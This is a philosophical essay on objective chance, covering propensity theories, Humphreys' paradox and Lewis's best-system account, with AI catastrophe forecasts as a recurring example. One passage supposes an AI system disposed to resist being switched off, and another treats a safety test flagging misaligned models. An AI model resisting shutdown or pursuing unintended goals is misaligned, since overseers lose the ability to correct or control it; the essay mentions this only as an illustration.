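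### Whether one outcome can test a propensity

Gillies regards single-case propensities as metaphysical rather than scientific, since no outcome could refute a claim about them. Defenders can reply that evidence can count against a hypothesis without refuting it. If a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that today's chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 50% or that it is 1%, a catastrophe should raise her odds in favour of 50% fifty-fold. If 2100 passes without one, those odds should fall by about half, because 0.5/0.99 is roughly 0.51. A single outcome is therefore evidence about the propensity, but it barely distinguishes similar values. A catastrophe would shift the odds between 8% and 7% by a factor of only 8/7.

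Eagle raises a harder version of the problem, taken from Colin Howson. To learn about one trial from another, we have to say which features they share and which can vary. If the propensity belongs to the whole state of the universe, no two trials share that state, so it seems we could learn nothing about one trial by observing another.

Whole-state propensities are testable wherever a good theory identifies which differences between unique situations don't matter. Two radium atoms in different laboratories are parts of very different situations, but physicists conjecture that almost nothing outside the nucleus affects the chance of decay, and measurements on enormous numbers of atoms are consistent with this. There is no such theory for AI catastrophe, so people can connect their evidence, such as experiments on models, to the propensity only by judging for themselves what is relevant.

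The calculation with 50% and 1% also relied on the Principal Principle. Without it or a similar principle, no outcome would count for or against any hypothesis about propensities.

### Lewis's complaint

Lewis doubted that propensity theorists were entitled to use the principle. In 1994 he challenged people who posit tendencies as basic features of reality to show that these tendencies deserve to be called chances. He could see how it might be reasonable to match credences to known symmetries and frequencies, but not to a mysterious extra quantity.

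Suppose physicists discover a new quantity, zeta. Every situation has a zeta value between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and the present world's value for AI catastrophe is 0.07. Why should anyone who learns this be 7% confident of catastrophe, rather than 93%? Calling zeta "propensity" makes 7% sound right, but the name gives no reason to be 7% confident.

If zeta is a basic tendency, we can't simply give the natural answer that outcomes with a high zeta happen more often. As Eagle stresses, two worlds could then contain exactly the same events and have different zeta values throughout. The mathematics shows at most that, over many independent trials, the frequencies have a very high *zeta value* for being close to the zeta values of the individual outcomes. To conclude that we should expect such frequencies, we have to assume that we should expect outcomes with a very high zeta, which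 was the point in question.

Ronald Giere tried to give propensities more content by using possible worlds. His account considers all the possible worlds that share our history up to now and gives them equal weight. The propensity for AI catastrophe is the proportion of these worlds in which it happens. Bas van Fraassen objects that it isn't clear why what happens in other worlds should affect our expectations about ours. It also isn't clear why each world should have the same weight.

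Propensity theorists can respond that every theory of chance has to assume something without justification. If Strevens is right that justifying the Principal Principle is much like justifying induction, no theory of chance will derive the principle without such an assumption, and it is unfair to demand this of propensity theories alone. A propensity theorist may hold that it is rational to expect what the world tends strongly to do. *Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle* (2015) finds that recent propensity theories do not justify the step from propensities to single-case credences. That is probably correct, but a propensity theorist can still accept the step without a justification.

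This option is easier to defend for radium than for AI catastrophe. People who have set their credences by the half-life of radium have an excellent record of predicting how much of a sample will decay. Nobody has a comparable record of setting credences by the propensities of whole civilisations, so for AI catastrophe the assumption would have to be accepted without supporting evidence.

### Eagle's wider case against propensities

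Eagle considers none of his twenty-one arguments decisive, and he doubts that anyone could consistently accept all their premises. Several of the arguments concern more than testing and belief.

One objection to propensity theories concerns the probability axioms. Subjectivists can argue that credences should obey them because a person whose credences don't will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Nothing similar explains why the strengths of physical tendencies should add up to 1. A propensity theorist could say that we discovered this about nature, just as we discovered how forces combine. Eagle replies that we would then know something about how tendencies behave in our world but still lack an account of what probability is. Conditional probabilities make the problem worse, since some of them would have to be tendencies of later events to produce earlier ones (Humphreys'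 paradox).

Another argument starts from classical statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases from the motions of their molecules. It gives very successful probabilities between 0 and 1, although the underlying laws are deterministic. If propensities require indeterminism, these probabilities aren't propensities, and perhaps those of coins and roulette wheels aren't either. Giere was willing to treat large-scale probabilities of this kind as useful fictions. Popper insisted that large-scale events are indeterministic too, a reply Eagle considers ad hoc. If Giere is right and even a roulette wheel has only fictional probabilities, a claim that the chance of AI catastrophe is literally 7% needs a special defence.

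Eagle also suspects that the word "propensity" explains no more than saying that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If a propensity is just whatever makes a probability statement true, a frequentist could believe in propensities too. If it is something more, someone has to show that it exists. Popper's comparison with forces is the best reply, because physicists also accepted forces for their usefulness before anyone could say what they were. But the comparison is limited, because the force on a body of known mass fixes its acceleration, whereas a single-case propensity is compatible with any frequency.

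Eagle thinks the most defensible remaining version treats propensities as basic probabilistic powers of whole arrangements of things. He considers the need to believe in such powers reason enough to reject the theory. Philosophers who already believe in basic causal powers will find these probabilistic powers easier to accept.

### Suárez's proposal: propensities explain chances

Many of these difficulties depend on what Suárez calls the identity thesis, that objective probabilities are propensities and propensities are probabilities. Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, rejects this thesis and distinguishes a propensity from the chances it explains. A coin's propensity is a property of the coin or of the whole tossing setup. On each toss, the propensity shows itself in a single-case chance, such as 0.5 for heads. Frequencies in a series of tosses are distinct from both, and experimenters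 use them to test statistical models of the chances.

Suárez draws on Peirce, who wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much as a man has a habit. A habit explains what the man does, but it is distinct from his actions and needn't be a number. Popper defined probabilities as propensities, whereas Suárez, like Peirce, uses propensities to explain why a coin or an atom has the chances it has.

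Without the identity thesis, there is no need to find a physical tendency behind every conditional probability. The account is also compatible with determinism. A coin's shape and the way people toss it might give heads a chance of 0.5 even if the laws of motion fix the result of every toss. But Suárez deliberately leaves open what chances are, so Lewis's question about why they should guide belief still needs an answer.

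The distinction matters for AI because people can have good evidence of a disposition without having a corresponding chance. Suppose researchers established that a certain type of AI system is disposed to resist being switched off. That disposition would be real and might help explain a catastrophe. To derive a 7% chance of catastrophe by 2100, they would also need to explain how the disposition combines with everything else that will happen this century, and why 7% is the right number.

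## Humphreys' paradox: whether tendencies can be probabilities

If you spend an evening with someone who has influenza, the visit has some tendency to make you ill. If you fall ill next week, your illness will have no tendency to cause the visit, which will already be over. Tendencies seem to run only from causes to effects, but if there is a probability of flu given exposure, Bayes' theorem also yields a probability of exposure given flu.

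The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued from this mismatch that propensities can't be probabilities. Wesley Salmon reported an early version of the argument in 1979, with an example that *Can There Be a Realist Single-Case Interpretation of Probability?* (Milne 1986) repeats. Suppose we can calculate from statistics that a certain person probably died of a gunshot to the head. It would be strange to say that the corpse has a strong propensity to have had a bullet go through its skull.

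The earlier figure of 62.5% for rapid AI progress given a catastrophe is just as odd if we read it as a tendency. An odd result isn't necessarily a contradiction, but Humphreys derived one in his 1985 paper, "Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities".

### The photon and the mirror

A source emits a photon, which may or may not reach a half-silvered mirror. If it does, the mirror may reflect it or let it through. Both steps are irreducibly random. Write $I$ for the photon's arrival at the mirror, $T$ for its passage through, and $B$ for all the conditions at the start that affect the propensities. $\Pr_t$ is a propensity at the starting time $t$, before either event. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, restates his three assumptions about the apparatus:

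$$\Pr\nolimits_t(T \mid I, B) = p > 0$$

$$0 < \Pr\nolimits_t(I \mid B) = q < 1$$

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(T \mid \text{not } I, B) = 0$$

So $q$ is the propensity to reach the mirror and $p$ the propensity to pass through on arrival, while a photon that misses the mirror can't pass through it. The fourth assumption is a principle of conditional independence, which says that later events make no difference to the propensities of earlier ones:

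$$\Pr\nolimits_t(I \mid T, B) = \Pr\nolimits_t(I \mid \text{not } T, B) = \Pr\nolimits_t(I \mid B) = q$$

Now let $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$. By Bayes' theorem, the propensity to arrive given passage is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2} = 1.$$

But the independence principle puts the same propensity at 0.8. Other values of $p$ and $q$ don't remove the conflict, since the theorem always gives 1 and the principle always gives a number below 1.

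The contradiction also appears without Bayes' theorem. The overall propensity to pass through is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. To find the propensity for the photon both to arrive and to pass through, we can multiply the propensity to arrive by the propensity to pass given arrival, which gives $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Or we can multiply the propensity to pass by the propensity to arrive given passage, which gives $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The probability calculus requires the two results to be equal.

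The philosopher John Norton prefers a quicker version of the paradox, which he gives in the University of Pittsburgh's *Propensities* (2008). Independence is symmetric in probability theory, so if a photon's arrival at a mirror is independent of its passage through the mirror, its passage must also be independent of its arrival. But passage does depend on arrival, because a photon has to reach the mirror to pass through it.

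The replies contain no objections to the three assumptions about the apparatus, so either the independence principle is false or propensities don't obey the ordinary probability calculus. Humphreys accepts the principle and still believes in propensities, but he thinks standard probability theory doesn't describe them correctly and so isn't a universal theory of chance.

### Milne's problem about settled events

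Anyone who rejects the independence principle needs another account of the propensity to arrive given passage. If a conditional propensity measures how strongly one event influences another, this propensity should be zero, since nothing influences the past. Swinburne (2002), in his introduction to *Bayes's Theorem*, shows that no cause would then have any propensity to produce anything. If the propensity to arrive given passage is zero, so is the propensity for the photon to arrive and pass through, and therefore so is the propensity to pass through given arrival. The same argument applies to every cause and effect.

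Another possible answer is that the propensity is 0 or 1, because the photon's arrival is already settled by the time it passes through the mirror. This agrees with Bayes' theorem for photons that pass, since all of them must have arrived, but not for photons that don't pass. Each of those either reached the mirror or didn't, so its propensity to have arrived would be 1 or 0. Bayes' theorem instead gives about 0.67, which is the propensity to arrive and bounce off (0.4) divided by the propensity not to pass (0.6).

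| Rule for the backward propensity | Arrival given passage | Arrival given no passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 1 | 0.67 |
| Later events make no difference | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Later events have no influence, so zero | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier events are already settled | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Milne raised a separate objection to every theory that assigns physical probabilities to single cases, based on the idea that earlier events are settled. A fair die has a probability of 1/6 of landing on six and 1/2 of landing on an even number, so the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. Milne's objection is that nothing in the world has this value, because an even result can only come about as a two, a four or a six, and once it has, a six is either certain or impossible.

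His other example uses two coins. If someone tosses them one after the other, the probability that the second lands heads given that the first did makes sense as a single-case chance, but the probability that the first lands heads given that the second did does not. The first result is already settled when the second coin is tossed, and the second coin doesn't determine it. If someone tosses both at once, neither conditional probability makes sense as a single-case chance.

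Milne sees three ways to avoid his conclusion, but he would rather give up single-case chances than accept any of them. A theorist could ignore conditional probabilities, but they distinguish probability theory from the general mathematics of quantities like area and volume. She could also deny that single-case chances between 0 and 1 require an open outcome, or hold that the past is as open as the future.

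Antony Eagle later examined whether past events could have chances between 0 and 1. According to Emery's review of *Chance and Temporal Asymmetry*, Eagle concludes that the concept of chance allows this, but that the causal structure of our world means it rarely if ever happens. On this view, the idea of an open past is coherent but of little use against Milne, whose examples of a die and coins are set in our world.

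### Measuring every propensity from the start

The most popular reply to both problems is that they come from misunderstanding what "given" implies about time. David Miller, who defends Popper's later theory, says that the propensity for $A$ given $C$ belongs to the world at the starting time $t$, not at a later moment when $C$ has already happened. It is the propensity of that world to develop into one in which $A$ happens, on the supposition that it develops into one in which $C$ happens. The supposition leaves open what happens between $t$ and $C$, including whether $A$ happens.

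On this reading, a conditional propensity is a ratio of two tendencies of the initial situation. Before the throw, a die has a propensity of 1/6 to produce a six, and so an even number, and a propensity of 1/2 to produce any even number. The ratio is 1/3, and it doesn't matter that the propensity for a six is never 1/3 after the die lands on an even number. In the AI example, today's world would have a propensity of $0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.025$ to produce both rapid progress and a catastrophe, and a propensity of 0.04 to produce a catastrophe. Dividing the first by the second gives the 62.5%, so no influence has to travel backwards in time.

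Humphreys calls this the co-production interpretation. Its defenders reject the independence principle. McCurdy, in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996), argues that the principle is false of the photon, and that we can see this without probability theory. The apparatus can't produce a photon that passes through the mirror without producing one that reaches it. So the propensity for a photon to reach the mirror, given that it passes through, must be 1, as Bayes' theorem implies. Miller's *Single-case probabilities* defends propensities against both Milne and Humphreys.

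Humphreys answered in 2004 with the example of a perfectly shielded but imperfect radiation detector that surrounds a source of alpha particles and registers some of those emitted. McCurdy had said that the photon's arrival and passage share causes between the start and the arrival. But radioactive decay is random, so nothing before an alpha particle's emission could guarantee it, even if the detector later registers the particle. Humphreys concludes that the propensity for emission is the same whether or not detection follows, so the independence principle is true here and the paradox returns.

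This is a problem for McCurdy's remark about shared causes, but not for the ratio. Suppose the source has a propensity of 0.3 to emit a particle in a given second, and the detector registers 90% of emitted particles. The propensity for emission and detection is 0.27, and so is the propensity for detection. Because the detector can't register a particle that the source never emitted, the ratio is 1 no matter how random the decay is.

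Humphreys' more general answer is better. Propensities were attractive because they described physical dispositions to produce outcomes. If a conditional propensity is just a ratio between two tendencies of the initial situation, it doesn't describe any physical relation between the photon's arrival and its passage. In that case, Humphreys says, "there are conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities", where "absolute" means unconditional.

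Miller could accept this and still account for the physical relation. At the start, the photon has a propensity of 0.4 to pass through the mirror. Its arrival at the mirror physically raises that propensity to 0.5, so the forward ratio of 0.5 is a propensity the photon will have if it arrives. The backward ratio of 0.67 doesn't correspond to any later propensity, because a photon that has failed to pass through never has a propensity of 0.67 to have arrived.

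Fitelson (2003), reviewing *Bayes's Theorem*, which contains one of Miller's replies, judges that Miller has sketched a coherent propensity theory that satisfies the probability axioms. Fitelson seems to be right that the theory is consistent, but Miller and Humphreys still disagree about whether it gives conditional propensities enough physical meaning.

Donald Gillies gives a related reply on behalf of his long-run theory, in which propensities are tendencies to produce frequencies. Suppose one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200, 2% of them defective. The first makes eight defective frisbees and the second makes four, so the probability that a defective frisbee came from the first machine is 2/3. A finished frisbee can't have a tendency to have come from a particular machine, but Gillies says the probability describes repetitions. If someone picks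 a frisbee at random every day, and we count only the days on which it is defective, it will have come from the first machine about two-thirds of the time.

This long-run theory gives backward probabilities an objective meaning and does not use the independence principle. Humphreys objects that it brings back the reference classes that single-case propensities were meant to avoid. Suárez adds that the theory remains inconsistent if it identifies propensities with probabilities, and is no longer empiricist if it doesn't.

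### Doing without backward propensities

A simpler idea is that backward propensities don't exist, and that a theory of probability shouldn't require them. In Kolmogorov's system, any event with a probability above zero can serve as a condition. In 1955, the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published axioms that instead start from conditional probabilities and let us specify which events can serve as conditions.

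A propensity theorist can then leave passage through the mirror off the list. The propensity to pass given arrival is still 0.5, and the propensity to do both is still 0.4. The propensity to arrive given passage has no value, so it is neither 1 nor 0.8. This rejects both the independence principle, which assigned it a value, and Kolmogorov's guarantee that it has one. Humphreys had set aside the more extreme view that talk of backward propensities is meaningless. We can understand what a propensity to have met a flu carrier would be, even if there is no such thing.

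In *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, Lyon (2014) agrees that combining Rényi's axioms with a ban on backward propensities solves Humphreys' paradox, and that a similar move solves Milne's problem. He then argues that both problems are special cases of a much more general one, which causes trouble even for propensity theorists who accept the combination.

Barometers give one reason to suspect that banning backward propensities isn't enough. A sharp fall in a barometer makes a later storm more probable, but the barometer has no tendency to produce the storm, because low air pressure causes both. So the probability of a storm given the fall doesn't measure the strength of a tendency, just as the probability of exposure given flu doesn't. A propensity theorist who wants every conditional probability to be a tendency of the condition to produce the outcome would have to ban these cases too.

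### Two uses of "given"

In *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that the paradox results from using one expression for two different things. Sometimes "the probability of $A$ given $B$" means the usual ratio of two probabilities. At other times $B$ is the setup that produces $A$, as in "the probability of heads given a toss". A setup is not one of its own possible outcomes, so there is no reason to expect a probability of the setup given the outcome.

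He recommends writing the setup as a subscript. If $S$ is the apparatus with the source and the mirror, the independence principle becomes

$$\Pr\nolimits_{S,\,T}(I) = \Pr\nolimits_{S,\,\text{not } T}(I) = \Pr\nolimits_S(I) = 0.8.$$

Schwarz admits that a setup including the photon's later passage is peculiar, and suggests imagining that someone makes the mirror opaque instead. No photon then gets through, but 80% still reach the mirror, so the principle is true. The result of Bayes' theorem becomes

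$$\Pr\nolimits_S(I \mid T) = 1,$$

which is also true, because within the original setup every photon that passes has arrived. The contradiction has disappeared, since the two formulas are about different quantities. Statisticians already live with a similar distinction. They calculate the probability of seven heads in ten tosses given a coin's bias, and many of them would deny that the bias itself has a probability given seven heads.

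Milne had already noticed part of this in 1986. Popper and others reasoned that because a probability depends on the conditions that generate an outcome, it must be a conditional probability given those conditions. Milne calls this inference a non sequitur, and thinks propensity theorists who avoid it can escape Humphreys' argument, but not Milne's own.

Schwarz's distinction removes the formal contradiction without giving up much, and it fits well with Miller's reading, on which all the propensities belong to the initial situation. A situation's tendencies to produce its possible outcomes can therefore be probabilities. But Humphreys was still partly right, because many of the ratios one can form from those probabilities don't measure any tendency of the condition to produce the outcome.

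Laggner (2026), in *Propensities Without Magnitudes*, draws the stronger conclusion that propensities and probabilities are different things. He favours Suárez's proposal, which also puts the propensity in a subscript and keeps Kolmogorov's axioms. Rani Lill Anjum and Stephen Mumford accept Humphreys' conclusion too, but think that tendencies have strengths on a scale with no upper limit. They point out that a cause can be stronger than its effect requires. For example, a fall from the tenth floor has more than enough force to break a glass that would break in a fall from the second. Laggner objects that this leaves no clear link between the strength of a tendency and a probability, which can't exceed 1. He concludes that propensities have no numerical strength.

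### Forward and backward probabilities in AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI contain conditional probabilities of both kinds. The probability of catastrophe given some policy, such as a treaty limiting the training of new models, runs from a possible cause to a possible effect. If the world has single-case propensities, this could be one of them. But even here, the setup use and the ratio use can give different values.

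Suppose that AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. A treaty would halve the chance of catastrophe in either case, from 20% to 10% if AI is very dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is fairly safe. Suppose also that governments are more likely to sign when the danger is greater, with a probability of 80% in the dangerous case and 20% in the safe one. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{treaty}) = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.082,$$

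$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no treaty}) = 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.056.$$

Catastrophe is more probable given a treaty, because a treaty is a sign of danger. If governments decided whether to sign without regard to the danger, the probability of catastrophe would be 5.5% with a treaty and 11% without one. A government deciding whether to sign needs these two figures, which describe what each setup would tend to produce. A historian who knows only that a treaty exists needs the probability given a treaty, 8.2%.

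Warning signs work differently. Call a model misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, and suppose that a safety test raises an alarm for 80% of misaligned models and 5% of the others. Both figures could be propensities, since they describe how the test responds to a model. But developers who hear the alarm want to know the probability that the model is misaligned. That probability runs from effect to cause, and the test's tendencies don't determine it. If 10% of models are misaligned before testing, it is

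$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 0.64,$$

whereas if only 1% are misaligned, it is about 0.14.

Norton thinks some backward probabilities of this kind are objective. He imagines a sensitive detector that sometimes announces a signal when there is none, and says the probability of no signal given an announcement is a property of the detector together with its environment. Isabelle Drouet, whose talk prompted his example, had proposed that a backward probability belongs to a new system that is as similar as possible to the original. By analogy, if a company trained thousands of models by a process that reliably made 10% of them misaligned, and someone picked one at random and tested it, the 64% could describe the whole arrangement of training, picking and testing.

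But developers who have just heard the alarm are asking about one existing model. Its training is over, and it is either misaligned or not. On the propensity view, the chance that it is misaligned is now 0 or 1, so the 64% can only be a credence.

Forecasters often combine the two directions. Suppose the chance that this model will cause a catastrophe is 5% if it is misaligned and 0.1% if it isn't. After the alarm, a forecaster's credence in catastrophe should be

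$$0.64 \times 0.05 + 0.36 \times 0.001 \approx 0.032.$$

The 5% and the 0.1% could be propensities of the world with that model in it, but the 3.2% is a credence, because it depends on the 64%.

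## Best-system theories: chance as part of the best summary of events

David Lewis agreed with propensity theorists that chances are objective and apply to single cases, but he held that they are facts about the overall pattern of events. On his view, the chances are the probabilities in whatever theory summarises that pattern best. Two worlds with exactly the same events must therefore have the same chances, whereas they could differ if propensities were basic. If Lewis is right, a forecaster who asks for the true probability of AI catastrophe is asking what probability the best summary of the world's history assigns to it.

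### The mosaic

Lewis starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's denial that there are necessary connections between events. In a passage quoted in Loewer's *Humean Supervenience* (1996), Lewis describes the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". These facts cover the past, present and future, and include where particles are and what mass and charge they have, and on this view no deeper fact makes one event follow another.

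Humeans still believe in laws and chances, but they think of them as patterns in the mosaic. Lewis compared these patterns to the symmetry of a picture made of dots. The symmetry is just a matter of how the dots are arranged, so it can't change unless some dots change. In the same way, two worlds with the same mosaic must have the same chances.

Because the mosaic includes the future, today's chances depend partly on what happens later. Today's chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 could depend on events in 2090, or even in the year 9000. This doesn't require influence to travel backwards in time. Whether a football match in March was the highest-scoring of the season also depends on the matches in April, though nothing in April affects the March score.

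### How systems compete

Lewis's 1994 account begins with laws of nature. Lewis compares all the systems of true statements about the world. Some are simple but contain very little information, while others list so many facts that they are extremely complicated. The best system strikes the best balance between simplicity and strength, which is Lewis's word for informativeness, and the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from it.

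Some patterns are too noisy for exact laws. Atoms of the same kind decay at different times, and no short rule gives the time for each one. But Schwarz (2014) points out in *Best System Approaches to Chance* that a single curve for each element conveys a great deal about those times. For radium, the curve needs only one number, the half-life.

Lewis therefore lets systems assign probabilities to events. At this stage the probabilities are just numbers that obey the axioms of probability, so he isn't using chance to define chance. He adds a third virtue, fit, which is the probability a system gives to the actual course of history. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, strength and fit, and the chances are the probabilities it assigns.

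The need for simplicity produces chances between 0 and 1. In *From Chance to Credence*, Schwarz considers judging systems only on strength and fit. The best system would then assign probability 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that doesn't.

### A world of 10,000 coin tosses

Suppose a world contains nothing but 10,000 coin tosses, of which 5,037 land heads, in no simple order. Three systems could describe this world. In the first, the tosses are independent and each has a 0.5 probability of heads. The second is the same except that the probability is 0.5037. The third is a list of all 10,000 results.

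If a system gives every toss the same probability $p$ of heads, the probability it gives to the actual sequence is $p^{5037}(1-p)^{4963}$. This number is extremely small (about $10^{-3010}$ for $p = 0.5$), so it is easier to compare natural logarithms:

$$\ln L(p) = 5037 \ln p + 4963 \ln(1-p).$$

This quantity is the log-likelihood. The closer it is to zero, the better the fit.

| System | Log-likelihood | What the system has to state |
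|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | −6,931.47 | One very simple number |
| Probability 0.5037 | −6,931.20 | A number with four decimal places |
| Complete list | 0 | 10,000 separate results |

Among constant probabilities, 0.5037 fits best because it matches the actual frequency. But its advantage over 0.5 is only about 0.27, which means the actual sequence is about 1.3 times as probable under it. That gain is too small to justify the extra decimal places. The list fits perfectly, but it is far too long to be a good summary. The 0.5 system is therefore the best, and the chance of heads on every toss is 0.5, even though the frequency is 0.5037.

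Best-system theories are an important improvement on defining chance as actual frequency. If a radium atom's 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years were a frequency, exactly half of all radium atoms would have to decay in that time. As Schwarz notes, the number of radium atoms would then have to be even, but physicists would not infer that from a half-life.

But there is a limit to how far the chance can differ from the frequency. With 5,400 heads, a system with a 0.54 chance of heads would make the sequence about 80 trillion times as probable as the 0.5 system does, and that improvement in fit easily justifies one more decimal place. If heads and tails had alternated throughout, a short rule describing the pattern would fit perfectly, and no toss would have a chance of heads between 0 and 1.

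A system can also fit better by making the probability of each toss depend on the previous result. Schwarz considers a world with only ten tosses, which come out THHHTTTTHH. Independent tosses with a 0.5 probability of heads give this sequence a probability of about 0.001. A system that gives heads a probability of 2/3 after a head, and 1/3 otherwise, gives the sequence a probability of about 0.002. The fit is about twice as good, but the system needs an extra rule to describe only ten events.

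### Why a summary should guide belief

Lewis asked why a propensity of 0.07 should make anyone 7% confident, rather than 93%. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer, 2004) develops the best-system theory's answer. People can learn about events from a system's numbers only if they have a rule for turning those numbers into credences. Lewis's measure of fit rewards high numbers for true propositions, so it already depends on the rule that credence should match the number.

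Suppose someone adopts the opposite rule and has confidence $1 - x$ in any proposition to which a system assigns the number $x$. She will rate systems higher for assigning lower numbers to true propositions. Her best system will therefore assign 0.93 wherever Lewis's assigns 0.07, and she will still be 7% confident. Loewer thinks we match credence to the number because that is the simplest rule that leads to these credences.

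Loewer argues that it would be irrational to accept a system as the best source of information about the world and then reject the credences it recommends. He doesn't claim that anyone who ignores best-system chances has inconsistent beliefs or will lose money. His argument gives more reason to match credences to chances than a theory of basic propensities can, but its support is weakest where events are rare. If the best system gives each of thousands of coin tosses a 0.5 chance of heads, about half of them land heads, which is an obvious reason to be 50% confident that the next one will. *From Chance to Credence* concedes that not every event with a chance has many duplicates like this.

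### Undermining futures

For years Lewis thought his theory had a fatal flaw, which he called the "big bad bug". In the world of 10,000 tosses, the first 5,000 have produced 2,518 heads. Let $T$ be the proposition that the 0.5 system is the best system for this world, and $F$ the future in which all the remaining 5,000 tosses land heads.

According to the 0.5 system, $F$ is extremely improbable but possible. Its chance is $2^{-5000}$, or about $10^{-1505}$. The Principal Principle therefore requires

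$$C(F \mid T) = 2^{-5000} > 0.$$

But if $F$ happened, the world would contain 7,518 heads, the last 5,000 of them in an unbroken run. The 0.5 system would be a terrible summary of that world, so $T$ would be false. $F$ and $T$ can't both be true, and the probability axioms require

$$C(F \mid T) = 0.$$

The same credence can't be both zero and greater than zero. Philosophers call a future like $F$ undermining because the chances allow it but would have been different if it had happened. Propensity theorists don't have this problem, since a fair coin's propensity stays at 0.5 however the coin lands.

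Lewis could try to avoid this problem by calling $T$ inadmissible, since it contains some direct information about future tosses. But on his theory, nearly every statement about chances contains information about the future, and if all of them were inadmissible, the principle would be useless.

### The New Principle

In 1994 Lewis, Michael Thau and Ned Hall published a repair. Write $P_T$ for the probabilities that the system in $T$ assigns, and $E$ for any further evidence. The New Principle is

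$$C(A \mid T \text{ and } E) = P_T(A \mid T \text{ and } E).$$

Credence should match the chance of $A$ given $T$ and the evidence, not the plain chance of $A$. $F$ is incompatible with $T$, so its chance given $T$ is zero. When $A$ is $F$, the credence and the conditional chance are therefore both zero, and the contradiction disappears.

Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, explains the change by comparing chances to an expert's opinions. If you have seen a test result that your doctor hasn't, you should adopt the opinion she would have in light of that result, rather than her present one. Similarly, the 0.5 system gives some probability to futures in which $T$ is false, so if you suppose that $T$ is true, you have to add $T$ before you rely on the system's probabilities.

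The correction is usually tiny. Suppose, before the first toss, that the 0.5 system will be best if the total number of heads turns out to be between 4,800 and 5,200. The system gives this condition a probability of about 0.99994. For any proposition $A$,

$$|P_T(A \mid T) - P_T(A)| \le 1 - P_T(T) \approx 0.00006,$$

so the New Principle can't move a credence by more than 0.00006 from where the old one would put it.

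The correction can be large in a small world. Suppose a world contains only ten tosses, and the 0.5 system is best only if exactly five land heads. If the first nine tosses include five heads, someone who knows that the system is best should be certain that the tenth will land tails, even though its chance of heads is 0.5. Our world contains so many atoms that radium needs no correction of this size. An AI catastrophe would barely alter the statistics of atomic events, so if its chance followed from the chances in physics, the two principles would give practically the same credence. If its chance came from a pattern among only a few similar events, the correction could matter.

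Ismael (2008), in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, thinks Lewis didn't need to change the principle. She rejects the assumption that people who use chances to guide their credences must condition on the theory that supplies them. She recommends the expected-chance rule, which weights rival chance theories by one's credences in them. Conflict then arises only if someone is certain of a chance theory, and she thinks nobody is in a position to be, because part of the pattern that fixes the chances is still in the future. Bhogal and Hicks, in *What Chance Doesn't Know*, worry that this claim about certainty is too strong, because the past can give people good evidence about the future, and it seems they could sometimes rationally believe the true theory of chance.

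Bhogal and Hicks accept the New Principle but object to another part of the repair, the claim that the chance of $F$ given $T$ is zero. That claim requires statements about what the chances are to have chances themselves, and the theories physicists use don't assign them any. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the decay of atoms but not for the proposition that quantum mechanics is false.

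They also point out that undermining is strange even apart from credences. Best-system theories seem to violate the Basic Chance Principle, which says that if an event has a positive chance, it should be able to happen while having that chance. Schwarz describes a similar objection based on a world of 1,000 coin tosses with 517 heads. Most people would say that the coin's chance of heads could have been 0.5, 0.6 or even 0.9, and that at 0.9 the result would merely have been improbable. A best-system theorist has to say that a chance of 0.9 is impossible in that world.

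Bhogal and Hicks respond by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. Scientists reason about a world that contains one particle obeying Newton's laws, although those laws would be a needlessly complicated summary of one particle moving in a straight line. Bhogal and Hicks call such a world scientifically possible but metaphysically impossible, and say the same of a world in which a fair coin always lands heads. The theory can then assign some probability to the all-heads world without violating a suitably adjusted Basic Chance Principle. Other Humeans accept that their theory conflicts with a common intuition. That seems reasonable if the theory does everything else that scientists need from chances, but the conflict is a real disadvantage, because part of what many people mean by "chance" is that the chances could have been different even if the outcomes were the same.

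### Who decides what counts as simple?

A system's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. Schwarz gives the example of a complicated theory with 147 unrelated principles. We could invent a predicate, $F$, that is true of a thing if and only if it exists in a world where all 147 principles hold. The whole theory could then be stated simply as "everything is $F$".

Lewis rules out this trick by requiring every system to be stated in a language whose basic terms refer only to fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. But physicists might then find a theory that looks simple to them and never learn that it is complicated in the language of the truly fundamental properties. To avoid this, some Humeans let each theory come with its own list of fundamental properties, and accept that there is no neutral way to compare theories with different lists.

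Even in an agreed language, someone has to decide how much fit is worth a given loss of simplicity. In the coin world, 0.5 is clearly the best choice for 5,037 heads, but the choice would be harder with 5,150. A system that set the chance at 0.515 would then make the sequence 90 times as probable as the 0.5 system does. It isn't obvious whether that justifies two more decimal places, and if the answer is a matter of taste, the chance of heads is too.

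One could try to use a mathematical rule to decide how much simplicity to trade for fit. Schwarz notes that Lewis's approach resembles minimum description length, a method introduced by Jorma Rissanen in 1978. The method adds the length of a theory to the length of the data as described using that theory, and chooses the theory with the smallest total. Using 0.5037 instead of 0.5 shortens the description of our 10,000 tosses by only 0.4 bits, but stating four decimal digits takes about 13 bits, so the method favors 0.5. But it can't separate the 0.5 system from the complete list of results, because recording the results takes about 10,000 bits either way. To exclude the list, a Humean must give extra weight to the simplicity of the theory or insist that laws be general.

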